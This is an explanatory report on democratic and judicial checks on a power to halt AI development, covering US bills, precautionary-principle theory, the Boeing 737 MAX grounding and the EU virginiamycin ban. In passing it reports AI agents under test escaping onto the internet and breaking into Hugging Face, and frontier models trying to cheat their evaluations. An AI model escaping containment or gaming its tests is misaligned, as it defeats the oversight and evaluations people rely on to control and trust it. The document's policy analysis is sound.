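# Democratic and Judicial Checks on a Body with Power to Halt AI Development

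## What a power to halt AI development is, and what checks it

A power to halt AI development is the legal authority of a public body to order a developer to stop or restrict the training, internal use or release of an AI system. Training is the computation that produces a model. Internal use is anything the developer does with the model before outsiders can access it. A halt order is a single use of the power against a named developer, model or activity. Most proposals cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws often define by the amount or cost of the computation used to train them.

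Few governments have such a power written specifically for AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No American instrument specific to AI lets an official halt a system already in operation. Pressure to change this grew in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Members of Congress introduced bills within days.

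### The dispute

Critics fear that a body with power to halt AI development would write its own definition of danger, apply it to technical evidence outsiders cannot see, and do damage before any court could rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, expects industry capture, political misuse and legal uncertainty from any agency that decides when a model is safe enough to release. It thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high because AI models produce text and other expression, so an official who can switch one off has power over speech as well as commerce. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are "far more likely" to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an intrusion with it. He also expects companies to do no more than meet the government's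 standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. An earlier objection came after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* argued that investors would hesitate to back a new company that might fail to get a licence.

Defenders answer that states routinely grant such powers. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft type, a medicines regulator can suspend a drug trial, and a mine inspector can order everyone out of a dangerous pit, all under statutes with procedures and appeals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew the comparison with unsafe aircraft in June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*, 2026). The defenders' second argument, probably the better one, is that a dangerous system's developer already decides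 whether it keeps running. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, and that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for preserving governments' capacity to restrain AI in case they later conclude that further development carries unacceptable risks.

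Halting AI training is only partly comparable to grounding aircraft. A grounding takes a finished product out of service, usually after an accident, whereas a halt to training would stop work on a system whose dangers are still only predicted. The case for a halt therefore relies on precaution.

The two camps are closer on procedure than their language suggests. Cato calls pre-approval modeled on drug regulation "deeply flawed", yet it prefers a process written by Congress, with published reasons and a route of appeal, to the improvised one the White House ran in 2026. In the framework it published in June, Anthropic asks for an agency whose rulemaking is subject to procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad discretion. The two disagree about whether such safeguards would work for AI.

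### Four forms of halt

In a legislative ban, elected members make the decision themselves. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported such a bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Voters can see who chose a ban, and undoing it takes another vote. But an official still has to decide which systems the ban covers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Specialists disagree about whether a particular model does so, which gives that official much of the power the legislature seemed to keep.

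A licensing system forbids an activity until an agency approves it. The developer has to prove its case, and the agency can halt a project simply by not deciding. The AI Now Institute, which favours stronger regulation, argues that the American Food and Drug Administration is powerful because companies cannot sell a drug without its approval. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licences for frontier developers that would cover risks before, during and after development.

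Under an emergency-order power, by contrast, an activity is lawful until an official finds a danger and forbids it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would give such a power to the secretary of Homeland Security. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could first tell a company to limit access, cut computing resources or disable one capability, and could order a full shutdown only if that were proportionate to the danger. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a comparable power to the commerce secretary.

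Under informal pressure, an official makes a request without issuing an order, and the company complies because it expects something worse if it refuses. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest, and Perez finds no legal basis for the delay beyond voluntary agreements. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, and Cato, from the other side of politics, both say the administration's "voluntary" framework is in effect a licensing system. Cato considers it worse than formal licensing because it leaves nothing in writing to dispute. Companies have reason to take the threat behind a request seriously, since an export-control order, also in June 2026, led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

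### The checks

Some checks limit the body before it acts. When a legislature delegates decision-making power to an executive body, it can limit which AI systems the body may act on, what it must find first, and how severe a measure it may choose. American courts also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political weight. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI is therefore open to legal challenge. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviewed the laws that might be used, including export controls and the Defense Production Act, and concluded that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

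Rules on appointment and removal determine who runs the body and who can dismiss that person. If the president can dismiss the head at will, the head answers to someone the voters chose, but also has a motive to go after companies the president dislikes. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, weakens both that motive and the head's accountability.

Other checks apply to each individual order. Notice informs the developer of what the body intends and why, and a hearing lets the developer answer, before the decision if there is time and soon afterwards if not. A duty to give reasons requires the body to write down its finding and its evidence, which a court can then examine. In judicial review, the court asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Under the usual American standard, arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court sets aside a decision that the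 agency has not reasonably explained or supported. In complex technical matters, European Union courts correct only manifest errors, meaning plain mistakes of assessment. Both standards leave most of the technical judgement to the agency. Because a case can last for years, a court may grant a stay, which suspends the order in the meantime. An early stay may matter more than the final judgment to a developer that is losing customers every day.

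The legislature can also retain some control over the power after granting it. It can demand regular reports, question officials in public and set an expiry date, when the power or a halt order lapses unless someone renews it. Another check is to compensate those harmed by a halt, either in every case or only when the order proves unlawful. This gives the agency a reason to be careful, but if the sums are large enough, it also discourages the agency from ordering justified halts.

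The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 involved many of these checks. After two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, barred the type from American airlines and American territory on 13 March. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect at once under a statute that allows this in a safety emergency. The FAA's reasons fill two printed pages. It found only that wreckage and satellite data pointed to "some similarities" between the accidents, and so to a possible shared cause. The order had no end date and did not provide for compensating airlines, but anyone with a substantial interest could petition a federal court of appeals within sixty days. The FAA (2019) defended its conduct before a House committee in May, and it cleared the aircraft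 to return in November 2020, after what it describes as a 20-month review of the flight control system. The formal record makes the FAA look somewhat better than its conduct warranted. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) notes that the agency had been vouching for the aircraft while dozens of other countries grounded it, and Reints' *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (2019) reports that it was the president who announced the grounding.

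### Why the checks can fail for AI

Notice, hearings and reasons all depend on disclosure, but the evidence against a model may be too dangerous to disclose. For example, a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards proves there is a hazard, but disclosing it would show others how to bypass them. Trade secrets and classified intelligence are further reasons to withhold evidence. After the delays and withdrawals of mid-2026, Cato complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Judges can read secret material in a closed session, but if the developer cannot see it, the judges hear only one side. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the decisions of AI companies that would suit an agency equally well. Officials could withhold the content of a record for a stated reason and period, but would always have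 to disclose that the record exists.

Speed makes it harder for authorities to prevent harm and for developers to challenge a halt order. Perez considers courts and agencies least equipped to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act, and in July 2026 OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. This is a reason to allow orders without a prior hearing. But the June order against Anthropic lasted 19 days, less than a third of the time airlines had to file a petition against the grounding. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so a developer that wins in court a year later gains very little unless the court granted a stay at the start. A judge who is told that lives are at risk will be reluctant to grant one.

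An effective check needs independent expertise, which is scarce. Many of the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it, and most of the rest work for rival companies, for government or for evaluators who depend on the developer for access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's own proposal for regulation, found that the scheme depends on threshold definitions and assessor institutions that do not yet exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with a government evaluation body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Test results are also less reliable evidence than flight recorder data. Perez cites a July 2026 report from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in its evaluations.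 A judge who faces two sets of contested test results and has no independent expert to consult will tend to defer to the agency, and both standards of review encourage that.

Vague triggers are harder to judge, because the aviation statute also uses a vague one, an "emergency" related to safety, and leaves the rest to the regulator. Decades of accident investigation have clarified what that word means in aviation, but nobody has yet done the same for AI. Some triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act are countable, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct. Others, such as a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, could describe a catastrophe or an ordinary software fault. The bill may also be too narrow, and might well have missed the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast observed that it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming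 or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberate attack by testers) and systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices reach a preset level. AI regulators, however, have no agreed equivalent of a price to monitor.

### Five questions

Five questions bring out how far a halt power is under control, whatever the technology.

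1. Who decides? The answer in the statute and the answer in practice can differ. American workplace-safety law does not let an inspector who finds an imminent danger close the plant: the secretary of labor has to ask a court.
2. On what finding? The law may require harm that has already happened, a credible risk of it, or only the developer's failure to prove safety. It may also take away the choice, as European law on major industrial hazards does by requiring governments to prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient.
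3. For how long? An emergency order under the American Clean Air Act can last up to sixty days. The 737 MAX order ran until the FAA chose to lift it.
4. Who can reverse it? The possibilities include the body itself, a minister, a court and the legislature, and they differ in what each may examine. A court that can only send a decision back for better reasons may see the same halt return under a new date.
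5. How soon? The time that a reversal takes matters only against the time in which the loss becomes permanent, for the developer if the order was wrong and for the public if lifting it was.

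## The precautionary principle and its critics

The law must specify what an official has to know before ordering a halt. The precautionary principle is the best-known standard for dangers that science has not yet established. In its broadest form, it holds that uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out acting against it. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported variations on the idea in at least fourteen international documents and in the treaty provision on European environmental policy. American statutes seldom use the name, but the Clean Air Act requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

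### Three versions

The weakest version of the precautionary principle only rules out one reason for inaction. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite the lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that declines to act for another reason, such as expense, does not breach Principle 15. The principle also gives officials no new powers.

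A stronger version, which fits an emergency-order power, permits officials to restrict an activity on incomplete evidence. In 1987 ministers from the North Sea states accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before clear scientific evidence had established a causal link. The European Commission set conditions for such restrictions in 2000. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect, evaluate the science and find it inconclusive. Their measures must then be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. European courts also reject measures based on a purely hypothetical risk.

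The strongest version of the principle puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Under the World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists in Wisconsin, places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Drug licensing already works this way. Sunstein remarks that everything then depends on what the proponent has to show. One formula, from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, prohibits an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth gave the United States Senate a much stricter formula, which prohibits such an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Some developers could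 meet Stewart's test, but nobody could meet the stricter one, because no amount of evidence proves that a harm will never happen.

The choice between these versions also affects what a court can review. An official who acts under the permissive version must make a finding that judges can compare with the evidence. But an official who refuses a licence may have made no finding and simply remained unpersuaded, and it is much harder to show that such a refusal is unlawful.

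### Irreversible harm

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the case for precaution before most of these documents existed. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics could assume an action's effects stayed close to the person who acted. The effects of modern technology accumulate for decades across the whole planet, and people's power to cause them has outgrown their ability to predict them. Jonas concluded that when forecasts conflict, decision-makers should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He reasoned that humanity can do without even the greatest benefits of a technology but could not recover from extinction, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence because it is not theirs to risk.

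This reasoning covers only harms of that size, so it gives no reason to prefer the gloomier of two forecasts about a food colouring. Jonas also doubted that democracies would impose the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he considered whether a well-intentioned autocracy might do better. Anyone who suspects that precaution leads away from democratic control can therefore cite Jonas, one of the founders of precautionary thinking. But his rule about forecasts does not depend on those doubts, since a legislature can adopt it too.

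In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) used economic reasoning to argue that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor pays for an option to keep a choice open until more information arrives. A regulator who orders a temporary halt similarly keeps a choice open, while society gives up whatever it would have gained during the wait. The halt makes sense only if someone uses the time to learn something. The regulator also has to account for irreversible losses caused by the delay, such as the deaths of patients while officials study a useful drug.

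### The maximin argument

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a core version of the principle that even sceptics could accept. He built it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) quotes Gardiner's example of a person who must choose between two options without knowing the odds.

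| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | You receive $100 | Someone shoots you |
| Option B | You receive $50 | Someone slaps your wrist |

Maximin selects B, because a slap is better than a bullet. If you knew that A would almost certainly pay the $100, and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, A might be the better choice. Gardiner therefore took over three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

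1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The person choosing cares little for any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.
4. The threat is realistic. A catastrophe that someone has merely imagined does not count.

Daniel Steel's summary of Gardiner's rule, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, includes the further condition that the precaution must be certain to avert the catastrophe. This condition is hard for a halt to meet, because if one country bans a technology and others continue to develop it, the worst case may remain just as bad.

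Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein finds it implausible that regulators should care little about what they give up, as the second condition requires, because deep, immediate cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. He also makes the more basic complaint that the argument risks being trivial. People should pay one dollar to remove an unknown risk of disaster, but disputed regulations rarely cost so little.

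Steel goes further, arguing that Gardiner's conditions make the choice so easy that several decision rules agree on it, and that this agreement gives no guidance once the conditions loosen. Minimax regret, for instance, is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available result. If the good outcomes in the table occur together and so do the bad ones, someone who picks B can miss out on $50 at most, while someone who picks A may get a bullet instead of a slap, so minimax regret also favours B. But suppose, using numbers from Sunstein, that a cautious option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and a bold option yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin still favours caution, but minimax regret favours boldness, because the bold option can fall short by only 1 and the cautious option by 5.

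Sunstein would settle such cases by the size of the stakes. Caution is attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 means life or death, but if the difference is trivial, a regulator who follows maximin gives up a large benefit to avoid a small loss. He imagines a technology that might yield $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin requires banning it, which hardly anyone would want. A society that paid to remove every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might also have no money left to address ordinary hazards, including some with a 90 per cent chance of occurring.

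Economists object instead that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks they are wrong, because their objection presupposes probabilities and maximin is meant for cases without any. He adds that such cases are rare. Regulators can often estimate a range for the risk of a catastrophe, such as 1 to 5 per cent, and the argument for ignoring probabilities is then much weaker.

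*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to attend to the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically when nobody can put a precise figure on the odds, and risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight whether or not anyone can. The reason for a halt affects how long it can last. A halt based on ambiguity aversion loses its justification once researchers produce a good estimate of the risk, even one well above zero, while one based on risk avoidance could continue.

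### Ruin

Gardiner's rule applies when the odds are unknown. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that even a known and very small chance of ruin can be unacceptable. By ruin they mean a loss that allows no recovery, like that of a gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. They are concerned with ruin on the largest scale, such as human extinction.

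Suppose that an activity carries the same probability of ruin, p, each time, and that one occasion does not affect the next. The chance of surviving a single exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n exposures is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of ruin is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of ruin over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Over a thousand years it is about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as exposure continues. Taleb and colleagues point out that people accept such risks one at a time, and any reason that justifies taking the risk once also justifies taking it again.

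Second, they treat the harm of ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They conclude that anyone proposing an activity with a suspected risk of ruin must establish its safety with near-certainty.

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors confine the precautionary principle to harms that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. They exclude small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local and well studied, and they also exclude vaccination and most uses of antibiotics. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because, they argue, the plants can spread and interbreed beyond anyone's control. They also warn that officials often mistake a local harm for ruin, and that overreacting then usually does more harm than good.

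The formula is correct, but it assumes that p never changes. If the annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of ruin over all future time is only about 2 per cent. It therefore matters whether anything is bringing the risk down. A halt helps if people use it to make the activity safer before it resumes. If they resume under the same conditions, the halt has postponed the exposure without reducing the annual risk.

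The claim about infinite harm is more vulnerable. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Neil Manson considered a rule that the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. He objected that the precaution could also cause a catastrophe. A ban could impoverish a country and start a chain of events that ended in war. Someone can always tell such a story, and once both options carry a possible infinite loss, comparing their expected losses cannot show which is better. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same defect, because a different god might punish people who believe for that reason.

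Taleb and colleagues do not accept just any story. They require analysts to show from the structure of a system that harm could spread through it, even if the analysts cannot predict what form the harm would take. Gardiner similarly requires a realistic threat. Both requirements answer Manson's objection, but they make the case for precaution depend on evidence that a catastrophe could actually happen, rather than on infinite stakes alone.

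Genetically modified crops show how much room for judgement the precautionary principle leaves. Taleb and colleagues called the risk of famine without such crops a "red herring". Sunstein had used the same crops to show how a ban might cause deaths, because cheaper and more nutritious food could save many lives in poor countries. By 2024 he thought they looked "badly out of date" as an example of a potential catastrophe. Someone who believes in hidden risks can answer that years without disaster prove little, which is true of any rare event. But then no feasible amount of good experience would end a halt imposed on these grounds, and that is a serious defect in a rule for officials who must be accountable.

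### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle. He defines this version as a presumption in favour of strict regulation whenever there is a plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it leads to no decision at all, rather than to bad ones, because regulating, doing nothing and every step in between all create risks.

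Precautions can create risks by withholding benefits. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps useful ones from them. Precautions can also lead to harmful substitutes. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some of the materials that replace asbestos are known to cause cancer. American officials who wanted to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion had estimates that the change would save between 5 and 112 lives a year, at a cost of more than $200 million. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people relying on private wells with even more arsenic.

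Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal to psychology. People feel losses more keenly than gains, tend to believe that nature is benign, fear the hazards that come easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and side effects. As a result, they notice the danger a precaution is meant to prevent and overlook the danger it creates. These biases explain why someone might apply the principle badly, but they do not prove that any particular precaution is a mistake.

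Defenders have tried several replies, and Steel finds most of them inadequate. Some propose a minimum level of evidence below which the principle does not apply. That removes far-fetched dangers, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for a precaution's side effects reaches the same level. Per Sandin suggested that each precaution belongs to a context. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery, for example, is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs also promote resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision. Other defenders argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. But a regulation is an act of government, so the harms it causes would also fall under the duty not to cause harm.

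Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, the requirement that a precaution match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He makes this precise with two tests. The consistency test requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also count against it. The efficiency test requires officials to choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

Under the consistency test, an official first fixes the level of harm and the level of evidence that will trigger action. Suppose the trigger is a scientifically plausible risk of thousands of deaths, and the official proposes to close every nuclear plant in the country. If the replacement coal plants also present a plausible risk of thousands of deaths, the same trigger counts against the closure, and the official cannot use it to justify closing the plants. Stricter safety rules for the nuclear plants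 might pass because their side effects are smaller, and so might a one-month closure.

This largely answers the charge of incoherence, because a version that contradicts itself in a given case no longer applies there. When every available measure has side effects as grave as the threat, however, the principle gives no answer, and the official must compare costs and benefits or find another basis for the decision. The test also requires officials to study the harms of the halt itself, and they may not have time to do so in an emergency. That favours a short first order, which does less damage while the study takes place.

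Sunstein himself defends special precautions against catastrophic outcomes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even at a low probability; politicians delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution fall now and its benefits come much later; and some dangers have no known probability. His 2024 paper adds that strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and it mentions AI as a possible example. This is largely consistent with his 2003 criticism. That criticism targeted a rule that applied to every plausible risk, and he made an exception for harms that were "truly catastrophic".

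### Safety through trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, attacked the assumption that a society becomes safer by avoiding risks. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he used the example of a jogger, who is more likely to have a heart attack during a run but less likely to have one overall. Danger and safety often come from the same activity, so banning it for its dangers also removes its safety benefits. His main point was that people discover most hazards by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. A rule against any trial without prior proof of safety therefore prevents them from gathering the evidence needed for that proof. He also argued that growing wealth and experience make a society more resilient, meaning better able to recover from unforeseen dangers.

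Adam Thierer turned a similar view into a policy in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. In his view, a government that plans for worst cases will prevent the best ones. He thought society could deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and changes in people's habits.

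This argument is strong for ordinary products, and drug regulation shows the harm done by ignoring it. But trial and error cannot work when an error destroys the whole system, because nobody is left to learn from it. Taleb and colleagues agree with Wildavsky that progress has come from experiments whose mistakes did limited damage. They deny that their principle would stop people from crossing the road, because one pedestrian's fatal mistake does not kill everyone else, and others may learn from it. Lawsuits become inadequate even at a smaller scale, because a company can cause far more damage than it could pay for.

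Thierer's exception for serious harm narrows the disagreement further. He and a defender of the permissive version could both accept that officials may halt an activity after making a good case against it, but they would disagree about what counts as a good case. Thierer wants compelling proof, whereas a precautionary official would act on a plausible threat. The reasonable threshold probably depends on how far the harm from a mistake could spread. An experiment that can fail only in a laboratory or a single town may itself be the best source of evidence, but officials have a reason to ask for evidence beforehand if the effects could spread before anyone noticed them.

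### What evidence each version requires before a halt

None of these objections defeats the weak version. Sunstein calls it a truism, but a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before they accept any regulation. An official who relies on the United Nations wording needs evidence of a serious or irreversible threat and reason to think a halt is cost-effective. If a limit on use would give the same protection at lower cost, the wording does not support a halt.

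The permissive version is defensible if officials accept something like Steel's tests. They need a scientific assessment that identifies the harm and explains what remains uncertain, and they must examine the harms of the halt by the same standard. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. A halt is among the most severe controls, so on this scale it would normally need the strongest evidence.

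Catastrophe is an exception, where the maximin argument still holds in a narrow form. Officials can justify a halt without estimating a probability, but they must show that the catastrophe is realistic and far worse than anything the halt might cause, that the halt would prevent it, and that society can bear the loss of benefits. To claim ruin, they would also need to explain how the harm could spread and why nobody could stop or reverse it. Judges may be poor at estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster, but they can check whether officials have addressed each of these points and whether the record supports their answers.

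The version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on the innovator cannot be defended as a general rule. It would block much of the technology that makes people safer, and no one can prove that a technology will do no harm. It is defensible for a defined class of activities whose failure could be catastrophic, provided that the law sets a safety standard developers can meet. Otherwise, a licensing system would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. Under such a law, the official must show that an activity belongs to the class, and the developer must then provide evidence that it meets the standard.

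## The European ban on an antibiotic in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the member governments vote, banned four antibiotics that farmers had been adding to animal feed for years. One was virginiamycin, which the European Commission's scientific committee had not advised withdrawing. Its only producer, Pfizer Animal Health, sued. The 2002 judgment turned the permissive version of the precautionary principle into conditions that a court could apply.

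### The feared harm

Very small doses of virginiamycin make poultry, pigs and calves reach slaughter weight faster and on less feed. Doctors did not use it, but they used other antibiotics from the same family, the streptogramins. French doctors had prescribed one, pristinamycin, for thirty years. American regulators had approved another, Synercid, which Europe had not yet authorised.

According to the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), these medicines mattered more than their limited use suggested. The bacteria *Enterococcus faecium* and *Staphylococcus aureus* can cause dangerous infections in hospital patients with weak immune systems. Doctors treated resistant strains mainly with the antibiotic vancomycin, but the bacteria were increasingly resistant to that too, so Synercid might become the last resort.

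Virginiamycin in feed could make that last resort ineffective only if three things happened. Bacteria in the animals had to become resistant to virginiamycin. Those bacteria, or their resistance gene, had to pass to people, for instance through food. And the resistance had to protect the bacteria against the related medicines too, which is called cross-resistance. Researchers had already observed some resistance in treated animals, and a Danish state laboratory had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from animals and in bacteria that had infected French hospital patients. But both sides in the case accepted that nobody had yet proved that streptogramin resistance passed from animals to people.

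### How the Council overrode its experts

Denmark acted first, banning virginiamycin in feed in January 1998 under a safeguard clause that let a member state suspend an authorised additive because of new data or a reassessment of existing data. The Danish laboratory conceded there was no serious risk to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but it worried about losing medicines that doctors might need later.

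The Commission put the Danish evidence to its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition. In July the committee reported that Denmark had produced no new evidence that resistance was passing from livestock to people, and that the Danish data did not justify urgent measures. It added that doctors in countries that allowed streptogramins in both farming and medicine had not found pristinamycin any less useful. The committee shared the general concern about resistance genes building up in livestock, but it wanted figures on how much resistance was passing to people before a full assessment. It was firmly convinced that no harm would occur while researchers collected those figures.

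Denmark then submitted an experiment in which the resistance gene moved between strains of *E. faecium* in the guts of laboratory rats. The committee replied in November that the study added nothing new.

The Council withdrew the authorisation six weeks later. It could also rely on advice from the World Health Organization and several other bodies, which had recommended ending the use of antibiotics as growth promoters, either at once or gradually. The ban took effect in January 1999, but countries that had not already banned the antibiotics could allow them until 30 June. The Commission had to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000 in light of new research, but the regulation had no expiry date.

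### The court's test

Pfizer announced its main argument before it filed the case. Its corporate affairs director in Europe said there was "no scientific proof of a risk to human health", according to European Sources Online. Pfizer later added that the Council and the Commission had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and had put politics ahead of science.

The Court of First Instance, the lower of the two European courts that heard these disputes, dismissed the case on 11 September 2002. That day, the same three judges also dismissed a claim by Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. Most of the following rules come from the official summary of the second case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002).

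1. Officials do not have to wait for proof. If science is uncertain about whether a health risk exists or how large it is, they may act before the answer is clear.
2. They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The data available at the time must give the risk adequate support, even if they are not conclusive. Nor may officials demand zero risk.
3. They must obtain a scientific assessment that is as thorough as circumstances allow, from independent experts. If a full assessment is impossible, they may still act, at very short notice if necessary. How much risk society should accept is for officials to decide.
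4. They may reject the experts' advice, but only after examining all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the experts' reasoning. When the aim of the measure is to protect health, that must also be the only ground for rejecting the advice.
5. The measure must be proportionate. It must be suitable and necessary, it must be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim.
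6. Judges may not replace the officials' assessment with their own. They intervene only if officials made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

The sixth rule weakens the other five. In agricultural policy, the court would strike down a measure as disproportionate only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". Officials also have some discretion in judging technically complex facts. A company that can show its product is probably safe may still lose, because it has to show that no reasonable official could have thought otherwise.

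The court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), gives a democratic reason for this deference. Scientists advise, but the authority with political responsibility decides whether to ban a product. The judges accepted that protecting health justified the Council in departing from the committee's opinion on virginiamycin.

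In Alpharma's case, nobody had asked the scientific committee about bacitracin zinc, and the court held that officials could skip this consultation only in exceptional circumstances. It still upheld the ban, because the Council already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class and could exclude from feed any antibiotic that doctors also used.

The companies also had fewer rights because the ban was a general regulation. The Council argued that Pfizer could not challenge such a regulation at all, but the court disagreed. In *Alpharma* it explained that the ban had cut short the company's pending application for a new authorisation, a procedure in which the company had rights of its own. But the court also held that the right to be heard in a decision against a particular person does not extend to the making of a general rule, even one that singles out a company in practice. Pfizer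 had sent in two sets of comments on the Danish evidence and met officials several times, but by this reasoning the officials could have refused to hear it.

### The wait for judgment

Pfizer filed its case on 18 January 1999 and asked the court four weeks later to suspend the ban until it gave judgment. The president of the Court of First Instance refused on 30 June, the last day any member state could allow virginiamycin.

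The European Court of Justice's press release on the refusal, *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999), shows how hard it was to qualify for relief. Pfizer and Alpharma had to establish that the ban might endanger their existence or irreparably damage their market shares. The president found that they had not, because they could still sell the antibiotics outside the Community and neither had established that its factory would close. He also noted that the ban was not final, since the Commission would re-examine it by the end of 2000.

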